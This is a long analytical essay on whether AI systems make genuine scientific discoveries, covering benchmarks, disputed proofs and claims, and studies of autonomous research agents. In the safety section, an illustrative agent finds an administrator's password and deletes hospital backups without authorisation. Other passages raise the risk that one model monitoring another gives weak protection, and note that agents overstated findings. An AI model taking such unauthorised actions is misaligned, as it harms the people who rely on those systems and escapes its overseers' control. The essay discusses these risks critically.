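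Published papers also leave out much of what chemists learn in the laboratory. Experienced chemists rarely write down their tacit knowledge, such as which recipes need undocumented adjustments. Journals seldom publish failures either, so a model may recommend a material that several groups have already abandoned. More such papers won't help, but other data might, including the failures that an automated laboratory can record. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed experiments predicted how to make new compounds better than experienced chemists did.

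Their third concern is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. Raters tend to prefer familiar ideas, which may narrow the range of hypotheses a model proposes. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models about 100 papers in materials science and biology, and asked each model for ten new hypotheses per paper. They measured how similar the hypotheses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means essentially the same. For the materials papers, hypotheses from the same model averaged 0.72 and those from different companies' models 0.64. By another measure, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models to 3.6.

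This is good evidence that asking several models adds little variety. It doesn't show that preference training is the cause, since the models also learned from much of the same text. Bisht and colleagues claim only that the result is consistent with their explanation. The study also compares models only with each other, and ten chemists who read the same paper might propose similar follow-ups.

Finally, most benchmarks reward a single correct answer, whereas a scientist has to change course when an experiment goes wrong. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief in response to refuting evidence in only 26%. In the same evaluation, the underlying model's reasoning ability explained 41.4% of the variation in success, while the software around it explained 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues take this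 as proof that better software won't fix the problem. But it also suggests that better models might, which would weaken their claim that the problem isn't mainly one of scale.

Newer benchmarks have begun to test the whole loop. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) gives agents six research campaigns based on published experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. An agent chooses a batch of designs, receives measurements, and uses them to choose the next batch within a budget. To pass, it has to find good designs and deliver a model that correctly ranks unmeasured ones. Some agents ranked designs well but found too few good ones, while others did the reverse. The benchmark addresses part of the complaint about testing, but people still chose the campaigns and defined what counts as a good design.

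Bisht and colleagues think autonomous AI scientists are worth building and propose changes to make them possible, including training on simulations, a lasting record of the agent's beliefs and their strength, and a public register of every AI-generated hypothesis, including those that fail. Their conclusion therefore applies to today's designs. A co-scientist that helps a chemist find an electrolyte would still meet the looser wording of OpenAI's Level 4.

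### Who made the discovery?

Calling AlphaFold 2 the discoverer makes it easy to forget the many people who contributed to its success, including the biologists who spent years measuring the protein structures it learned from.

MIT Technology Review made a similar argument in a September 2026 article, which *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises. The magazine argued that AI companies insist their systems make discoveries themselves when they could present them as tools, like microscopes or supercomputers. It said new knowledge usually comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools. The article responded to Anthropic's disputed claim that its agents had discovered a new enzyme system. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists had told the agents which type of enzyme to search for.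 MIT Technology Review argues that asking whether Claude itself made a discovery allows only two answers, "breakthrough or bust", though it considers narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth studying to be legitimate scientific work.

*AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, an Economist article in Hindustan Times, reports that researchers are uneasy partly because AI companies now use the tool they sell. Credit matters for more than fairness, because a company credited with a discovery also gains prestige, and perhaps investment, from work that other people made possible.

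However, human discoverers depend on others too. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes how Albert Einstein relied on Marcel Grossmann for the mathematics of curved space, and checked general relativity against an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since the 1840s. We still credit Einstein with the theory. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, the philosophers Duede and Friedman also reject the idea that a discoverer must have special mental capacities, such as awareness of its own thinking or general understanding.

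A result can also be new even if people framed the question. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule for FunSearch, but nobody knew of the 512-point cap set until FunSearch found it. The attribution argument is a good reason to say exactly what people contributed, but it doesn't show that the machine contributed nothing new.

Whether expert framing was essential to a discovery matters for forecasting. If it was, a laboratory that runs ten times as many agents with the same number of experts may get far fewer than ten times as many discoveries.

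### New results from old concepts

Other sceptics accept that machines produce new results but deny that they produce new concepts. In Boden's terms, machines combine and explore but don't transform. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) defend this view in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. An agent decides what to do by having a language model predict a likely continuation of text, so they expect it to stay within a field's existing rules, even when it writes new tools for itself, because the same model writes those tools.

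They distinguish interpolation, which looks between known examples, and extrapolation, which looks beyond them, from what they call hyperpolation, which changes the dimensions that describe the examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics by finding a pattern in simpler expressions, which they count as extrapolation.

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of physics. He thinks that AI is good at induction (finding patterns in data) and increasingly good at deduction (working out what follows from given premises), but that it lacks abduction (inventing an explanation for something surprising). When Einstein began work on general relativity, Newton's theory of gravity made almost no known errors. The exception was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had explained by proposing an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A program trained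 to reduce prediction errors could have accounted for the orbit in the same way, so its training would have done little to push it toward a new theory of space and time.

Einstein instead imagined an observer in free fall, who would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are the same thing. Zahavy argues that a language model can't make this jump because it has no physical experience to draw on. He thinks simulated worlds, in which an AI could intervene and watch what happens, might supply that experience. He also accepts that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory.

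Franceschelli and Musolesi would look for a new programming paradigm, an unprecedented artistic style or a new non-Euclidean geometry as evidence that an AI can innovate. They doubt that anyone can test for this systematically, because designing the test would itself take transformational creativity. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind and another sceptic, proposes a more specific test in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

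Einstein had his insight about free fall in 1907 and had published it by 1911, so a model trained on his papers would already have the idea that Zahavy considers hardest. The test would then mostly measure whether the model could do the mathematics. An earlier training cutoff would better test whether a model could reach that idea on its own.

The physicist David Deutsch wants a system to solve a problem and show why it cares about that problem. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your*, he agrees that a model would convince him if it solved quantum gravity and explained why it had picked that problem. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes a November preprint on quantum gravity by the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who worked extensively with GPT-6 Astra. The preprint doesn't meet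 Deutsch's standard, because Chandrasekaran led the work and other physicists have criticised the result.

Almost every human scientist would fail all these tests too. Only one physicist produced general relativity, and most published papers develop ideas that somebody else introduced. Suppose a field of 10,000 researchers produces one transformational idea every ten years. A system that did as much research as 1,000 of them do in a year would have only about a 1% chance of producing such an idea, even if it were exactly as inventive as they are, so its failure would be very weak evidence that it was less inventive. In a fair test, judges would rate a huge number of machine and human papers by the same standard, without knowing which were which.

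The argument from prediction isn't decisive either. Franceschelli and Musolesi allow that further training could push a model away from the human text it learned from, and reinforcement learning can do this. A system that makes enough attempts may also eventually produce an unlikely idea. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) describes a more direct approach, in which a model deliberately changes some of a problem's assumptions while keeping its fixed requirements.

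But while dropping an assumption is easy, recognising which changes are worth pursuing is much harder, for people as well as machines. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out, and he faced years of hostility before winning a Nobel Prize for the discovery. No checker can reliably identify a fruitful new concept when it first appears. This is the best reason to expect that today's methods, which depend heavily on checkers, will transform concepts less often than they solve well-defined problems.

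### Unoriginal is not the same as safe

Some people conclude from arguments like these that there is little to fear. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) describes how people slide from the claim that AI's creativity is only "sophisticated search" to the conclusion that it isn't really creative, and so must be safe to use. *AGI isn't close*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that draws on Deutsch, argues that people don't yet know how to program a machine that creates knowledge, and calls the fear surrounding AGI unnecessary. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* says that language models only remix their training text and that AGI "will not sneak up on us".

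This is partly right. A system that can't invent is less likely to design an unprecedented weapon or drive a cycle of self-improvement that needs new ideas, so those dangers are further away if the sceptics are correct.

But an agent doesn't need an original idea to exceed its scope. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to analyse patient records, and the agent runs out of storage. It finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, logs in and deletes the backups to make room. Ordinary computing manuals describe every step, but nobody authorised the agent to take them. The Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988, couldn't learn, but it spread to thousands of computers by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in common software, and slowed many of them until they were unusable.

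The damage a system can do depends much more on its access, initiative and goals than on its originality. Adam's ideas were new to biology, but it could act on them only by growing yeast.

Franceschelli and Musolesi think today's agents can't transform a concept, but they still warn that growing autonomy could reduce human control. They recommend building agents that produce more original work, but are more worried about agents with real motivation of their own, which might prefer a task they enjoy to the one people gave them. An agent that sets its own goals and chooses how it learns might also change too much to remain a useful tool.

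Some of the sceptics' evidence also raises safety concerns. An agent that ignores evidence that its hypothesis is wrong may also ignore evidence that its actions are causing damage. If models from different companies tend to have the same ideas, they may also miss the same problems, so a laboratory that uses one model to monitor another could get less protection than it expects.

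## Are the ideas new and worth having?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrongly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, corrected him. Bloom had marked the problems "open" only because he didn't know of a solution himself, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

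The claims of autumn 2026 are much harder to dismiss. AI systems have since settled problems that mathematicians had studied for decades, and in November one of them helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A computer can check whether such a proof is correct, but not whether it contains a new idea or whether the question was worth asking. Sceptics base their case on those two points.

### Sixty-eight open problems

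A company's announcements are poor evidence of how good its system is, even when every result is correct. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) repeats the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint, from a lecture that year, that companies announce their successes and not their failures. Outsiders usually don't know what the attempts cost, how much mathematicians helped, or how much of the answer was already published.

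Their benchmark, built for the research group Epoch AI, deals with most of this. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his site, picking ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access. It had to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, a proof assistant. A separate program then checked that the model had proved exactly the stated conjecture or its negation, without adding an unproved assumption.

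Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved anything, and it solved two. At $300 an attempt, that is roughly $10,000 per solution. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which brought the total to five solutions for over $220,000. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns against treating the five as a score, because the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol. The successes were:

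| Bloom's number and the conjecture | Astra's answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a set of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums can't be much more compact than the powers of two | False | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: however slowly f(n) grows, some network needs infinitely many colours, although removing f(n) links makes any n of its points two-colourable | False | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
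| 126: the number of different primes that divide the pairwise sums of n numbers must grow faster than log n | True | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: a network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | True | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: every fraction from 1 up to 2 is the growth exponent for some problem about forbidden patterns in networks | True | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1931, is about sets of positive whole numbers in which no two subsets add up to the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. He conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best published construction had brought the largest number down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that this percentage can be made as small as desired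 if n is large enough.

That result is certainly new to history, but it will take longer to judge how new the idea behind it is. Astra's argument builds a series of matrices with special properties, and Bloom recast it in terms of lattices, or regular grids of points, while trying to understand it. He and Adamczewski caution that an overlooked small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. On a first look, they think the six disproofs of problem 74 from repeated runs contain three distinct arguments, so Astra wasn't simply reproducing one memorised answer.

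The score of 3% probably understates what the models can do in mathematics, because writing a proof in Lean takes a lot of work beyond finding the proof. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model settled another well-known Erdős problem, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, with an 18-page proof. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite.

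It was also soon out of date. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many from a single release by OpenAI. Epoch counts solutions from any source, so the 17 can't be compared with Astra's two. But a quarter of the problems, which Bloom had picked for their difficulty, were solved within about two months.

An earlier experiment shows why the choice of list matters. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 statements about Erdős problems then in Formal Conjectures, a library that Google DeepMind maintains, and the agent resolved nine. Contributors to the library had chosen which problems to translate into Lean, but not for their importance. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. In one of the others, the answer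 depended on which of several meanings of "density" Erdős had intended. Lean can't settle that kind of doubt, because it checks a proof of the formal statement, not whether the statement matches what the mathematician meant.

### Navier–Stokes and "The Drop"

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions in three dimensions. Neither OpenAI nor its model came up with the question. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000.

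Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* treats the problem as solved and reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Institute won't consider awarding its prize until a solution has been suitably published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it.

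On 6 October OpenAI released the batch of results that mathematicians now call "The Drop". Reported totals differ because sources count different things. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* gives 722 manuscripts, Understanding AI gives 706 significant results, and the Economist article in Hindustan Times refers to more than 300 open questions. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. OpenAI accepts that those without one could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

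Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many problems the model attempted. It would be far more reliable if it produced 700 results from 1,000 attempts than from 100,000. The Economist reports speculation that the papers were a by-product of training, since an unsolved problem with a checkable answer makes a very hard exercise for a model. If so, people chose many of the questions because a computer could check the answers. An advisory panel set up by OpenAI has since recommended that companies explain how they selected their tasks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

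### Is the Exponential Time Hypothesis false?

Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic both claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition lists three variables with a value for each, and is met if at least one variable has its listed value. The task is to decide whether all the conditions can be met at once. There are 2ⁿ combinations to try, and cleverer methods need fewer steps. The hypothesis is that exponential growth is still unavoidable, meaning that for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm solves every case in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps.

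To refute this, an algorithm needs a running time whose exponent eventually falls below every fixed multiple of n. An exponent equal to the square root of n would be enough. With 10,000 variables, it would reduce 2^10,000 steps to 2^100.

OpenAI says its model found such an algorithm on 16 October and that it checked the proof in Lean the next day. Before announcing the result on 26 October, the company arranged for a group of outside experts to examine it. The group's leaders are Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of MIT. They insisted that taking part didn't amount to certifying the proof. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) shows that the verdict was still pending on 7 November.

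The evidence has since grown stronger. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider examined the statement that OpenAI had verified in Lean and found it a correct version of the intended result, for a weaker bound that would still refute the hypothesis. On 28 November, Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation exists. The hypothesis is therefore very probably false, although a Lean check and a shorter proof do not replace a published verdict from experts.

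Szeider also found that the algorithm will never be useful in practice. On any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, the best version in OpenAI's paper tries every combination. That threshold has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The result still matters a great deal to theorists, almost entirely because they have used the hypothesis to show that hundreds of other problems are hard. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

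### What went into the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. This would tightly limit how far the number of primes below any given size can stray from a standard estimate. Minsky imagined an agent turning the planet into computers to prove the hypothesis, but Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to prove it.

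On 20 November Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean proof of 17 million lines. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes their checks. The proof uses the library's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem matches the library's statement, and several proof checkers accepted every step. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, which guards against a flaw in Lean's logic. These checks leave little room for doubt that the proof is correct.

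Nobody has read all of Levent Alpöge's argument for the Riemann Hypothesis, which would fill more than 250,000 pages in ordinary language, according to Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann*. Alpöge says he published it before mastering much of the mathematics around it, as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Brian Conrad of Stanford called this "completely outrageous" in a newspaper report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Similarly, a researcher at the start-up Physical Superintelligence used a Claude model to solve the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an 18-year-old problem about the advantages of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, who co-wrote the conjecture, thinks the proof is correct but doesn't fully understand it (UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year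 quantum computing problem*).

The Riemann proof has the best record of who had the ideas, because Alpöge described the collaboration in a note, which Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length. Mathematicians had long ago proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, called function fields. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov, depends on counting how many times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas from a toy version of the problem and steered the work towards the corresponding situation for whole numbers. Claude then proposed imitating Stepanov's counting with a long chain of standard constructions called theta lifts. The chain's length should be the square root of the length of the sum under study. Alpöge says this was one of dozens of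 suggestions that amazed him, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

So people supplied the question and the line of attack, and Claude supplied at least some of the decisive steps. Alpöge was no casual user; when he finished his first degree in 2014, he told an interviewer that his dream was to solve this problem (Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*). Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. That seems fair, though we can't tell from one success how well Claude would have done with a user of average skill or on its own.

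In March, Tao had said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* maps which fields of mathematics the proof's steps belong to and how often a step in one field relies on a step in another. He reports that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, and he compares Claude's approach to a chess computer's brute-force search. Zador isn't a mathematician, and he generated the map automatically. His reading still allows that the proof connected areas in a new way. In Boden's terms, the proof looks like combination on an enormous scale. Sceptics already accept that machines can combine ideas, but the proof undermines the assumption that combination can't achieve much.

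### Two results that nobody asked for

All the questions so far came from people. Two other results came up while a model was working on something else.

In August, before the full proof, Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to tackle the Riemann hypothesis. It failed but made progress on a related question about the zeta function. Anthropic calls the result an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended having a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians checked it, and another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version, which passed the standard validation tool. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed a "new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

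In the other case, OpenAI published a long paper on 24 November about multiplying large matrices. The time needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n to some power. The power is 3 for the schoolbook method and about 2.81 for Strassen's, and according to OpenAI's model the lowest possible is exactly 2.25. While reading the paper, Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed an intermediate step that may be just as important. It shows that a circuit that decides whether a list of n items contains a duplicate needs a number of logic gates that grows faster than n. Researchers had been trying to prove something of this kind for general circuits since the early 1970s.

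OpenAI hadn't mentioned it. Zamir says it isn't clear that anyone on the team had noticed it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. The Lean check covers part of the matrix result and doesn't fully cover this step. A separate preprint from 4 December states a bound of the same kind, but it hasn't been peer reviewed, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

In August the model produced a result nobody had requested and flagged it as worth a paper. In November a model apparently proved something remarkable as a step toward its target, but it took two specialists, Zamir and Williams, to recognize its value. They could do so because they knew what their field had failed to do for fifty years. A model could learn that from the literature, but it would also have to check its own intermediate steps against that knowledge, and a system that only tries to finish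 the assigned proof has no reason to do that.

### The disputed enzyme system

Biology also has a strong check, laboratory measurement, but a measurement takes longer than a proof and establishes something narrower. In September Amodei announced that Anthropic had used Claude to discover a potential successor to CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. About 950 agents searched for a type of enzyme that the company's biologists had chosen.

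*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), in The New York Times, reports that a group in Copenhagen disputes that the discovery was new. The group says it had studied the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right about its earlier work, the result fails Boden's test of historical creativity. It could still be psychologically creative if the agents reached it independently.

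A leak of information from one to the other is also hard to rule out. GPT-5's ten solutions came from published papers, so anyone could look them up, but a literature search won't reveal what a laboratory has in its notebooks or what its members have typed into a chatbot. Some researchers now keep their ideas away from AI for this reason. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, spent almost 12 years on a different proof of the Riemann hypothesis without using AI. According to Conrad, this was partly because he worried that a model might produce a proof without giving due credit.

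The argument over priority doesn't settle whether the enzyme system is worth having. Calling it a "successor to CRISPR" is a forecast. A useful gene editor has to act at the chosen place in human cells, make few mistakes elsewhere, and be small enough to deliver into the body, and each of these takes years of experiments. AlphaFold gives an idea of the pace. Demis Hassabis won a share of a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. Isomorphic Labs, the Google DeepMind spin-off that develops drugs with a later version, has 17 candidate molecules in development, but The Economist still describes their becoming medicines as a future event.

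### Nine hundred agents choose their own questions

No proof checker or decisive measurement can settle most research questions. The largest study of how agents do research without them appeared in November 2026 on alphaXiv, a site where researchers discuss preprints. More than 40 co-authors, from MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, followed 936 agents in human-run laboratories for 12 weeks. According to Times Higher Education, people set broad themes, all within AI research, such as how to train language models after their initial training and how to work out what happens inside them. The agents picked the hypotheses, designed the experiments, analysed the results and discussed them in 229 chat rooms they had created. They produced 936 studies.

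The researchers then had language models compare these studies with recent human preprints. The agents' work scored higher on experimental rigour, clarity, details needed for replication, and matching claims to evidence, but lower on novelty and significance. Of the human papers, 89% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Without human direction, the agents tended to test small, freely available models and minor variations on existing benchmarks.

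The comparison favours people in one respect, so it supports the sceptics less strongly than it appears to. Human researchers abandon many projects and post the ones they think worth reading, whereas each agent typically took one study through to publication. The 936 therefore include the kind of project that a person might have dropped early. Cost may also partly explain why the agents preferred small models. A fairer comparison would let the agents discard their weaker studies, or include the projects that people gave up.

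The agents' advantage in rigour is doubtful for a different reason. The judges read the manuscripts, and a manuscript can describe a careful experiment that the program didn't carry out. The study found that when evaluation relied on the text alone, agents often overstated findings of no effect and overlooked errors in their code. One laboratory started a journal in the final week and found that running the code and data exposed flaws that text-only AI review had missed. This objection applies less to the finding on novelty, since a new concept ought to be visible in the text, but a language model may still mistake an unfamiliar label for a new idea or miss a new idea described in familiar words.

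Because agents are cheap to run, even 20% is a large number of papers, about 187 studies with something new in them in three months. But they are hard to find. If a reviewer recognised all 187 but also wrongly picked one in five of the other 749, that would add about 150 papers, and only a little over half of the selection would contain anything new.

### Ideas that looked better on paper

An older experiment seems to contradict the alphaXiv study. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote research proposals, and others reviewed a mixture of human and AI proposals without knowing which were which. On a ten-point scale, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, but they rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible.

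The system behind the AI proposals generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct. The human writers said the ideas they submitted were often no better than their average. Still, the result was hard to dismiss, and it encouraged people who thought models might be better at coming up with ideas than at testing them.

A year later, the team tested whether the ideas worked. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), it randomly assigned one proposal to each of 43 researchers. Each spent more than 100 hours carrying out the proposal and wrote a short paper. When reviewers scored the finished work, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI ideas lost their original advantage, and the human ideas now scored higher on several measures.

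Some of the originality reviewers saw was probably just that nobody had tried the idea, sometimes for good reason. Researchers have usually run experiments similar to the ones they propose, so they have a sense of what will go wrong. The models in these two studies are now very old, so the scores are weak evidence about today's systems. The method is still useful, because it shows that an opinion about an untested idea can reverse once somebody carries it out. This also helps reconcile the studies, since the alphaXiv judges read about completed research and Si's first reviewers read plans.

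### When people judge the finished paper

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers that hadn't yet appeared, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers. The agents did all the engineering. The original authors, who were best placed to judge, rejected both resulting papers, and a repeat of one with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. Still, the agents were given good questions, so poor taste in choosing questions can't fully explain weak AI research.

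Peer reviewers have been kinder to The AI Scientist. Its developers submitted three manuscripts of their choosing to a workshop, and one passed review. The Economist notes that almost a third of the human papers failed, which means about 70% passed. If each of the system's papers had also had a 70% chance, the probability of at most one passing would have been about 22%. The system's papers could therefore be as good as the average human submission or a good deal worse. Reviewers at such a workshop judge whether a paper is competent and on topic, not whether it would change anybody's mind.

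### Solving problems and posing them

Adamczewski and Bloom say their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it. The evidence may seem to show that machines can now answer good questions but can't ask them.

The evidence doesn't quite allow that, because two things vary together. The great successes involve questions that people chose and answers that a computer can check. In the alphaXiv study, the agents chose their own questions within a theme, and nothing could check the answers reliably. Either difference might explain the gap in quality. Sorting the cases by both gives this:

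| | A proof checker can settle the answer | Readers have to judge the answer |
|---|---|---|
| People pose the question | Erdős problems, Riemann hypothesis: frequent and spectacular successes | First Proof: passing answers to 7 of 10 problems. Kirgis and colleagues: both papers rejected |
| The system finds the question | The August zeta result and the circuit bound, both by-products | 936 agents: careful papers, few new concepts |

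(First Proof is a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but never published. In its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems, and thirty referees graded the written proofs without seeing who had produced them.)

In the top row, where people pose the question, AI's success seems to depend a lot on the kind of answer required. Mathematicians have firm standards for a proof even without a computer, and AI does well by them. It did badly in Kirgis's cases, where somebody had to decide which experiments would make a convincing argument. The bottom left, where systems choose their own questions in mathematics, is nearly empty. Results there would be the most informative, because bad answers would no longer make it hard to tell whether the questions were bad.

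To test whether an AI system's ideas are new and worth having, researchers could ask it for 40 conjectures worth proving and ask mathematicians in the same field for another 40. An editor would put them all in the same style and remove any that are already in the literature. The same solver would then work on the remaining conjectures, with the same budget for each, and Lean would check its proofs. Specialists who don't know where each conjecture came from would say which ones they want to work on. Two years later, someone would count how many had led to further results by people outside the experiment.

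Forty conjectures from each side would be enough to detect a large difference. If 60% of the human conjectures and 30% of the machine's led to further work, a study of that size would have about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap. The number that have led to further work after two years matters more than the specialists' first opinion, both because of what Si's second experiment showed and because specialists may undervalue a question that doesn't fit their field's current interests. Two years may be too short for the most original questions; non-Euclidean geometry, for example, took decades to win acceptance.

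For fields without proofs, Si's design needs one more step. Researchers would randomly assign questions posed by people and by an AI system to human and AI teams, then have other experts judge the finished work after running the code. If the system's questions led to worse work from both kinds of team, the weakness would be in posing questions. AI teams might instead do worse regardless of who posed the question, which would show a weakness in carrying out and interpreting research that can't be checked automatically.

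## How much of research runs without people, and does it go faster?

AI research takes a lot of work besides having ideas, such as writing code, watching training runs and working out why an experiment crashed. Agents can help with all of this work even if the research questions they would choose for themselves are dull. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures in September 2026 on how much of it their agents do, and OpenAI added more in November. It is harder to tell whether AI now improves faster as a result, and whether such a speed-up would lead to further speed-ups.

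### Counting agent hours

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. In May, the agents' total was still smaller than the people's. OpenAI counts the workdays of everyone in the research organisation, including managers and the people who maintain its computing systems.

Use has since grown quickly. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used agents that would have cost a customer $2,400 a day, up from about $600 in mid-August, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Infobae reports that agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 3.1, which is per day of human work. More than a tenth of researchers had at least 16 agents running at once, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты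 OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

But an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach still counts as a full agent-workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per researcher reached a record high in August, but researchers also had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

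### What agents finish on their own

Success rates are more informative. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each agent's task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

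In November OpenAI reported how often agents succeed on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI warns that part of the increase may come from people getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If researchers delegated equal numbers of both, agents would succeed at 52%. If researchers then made three quarters of the tasks monitoring, the rate would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. The rate can also fall without the agents getting worse, when researchers trust them more and start giving them harder work.

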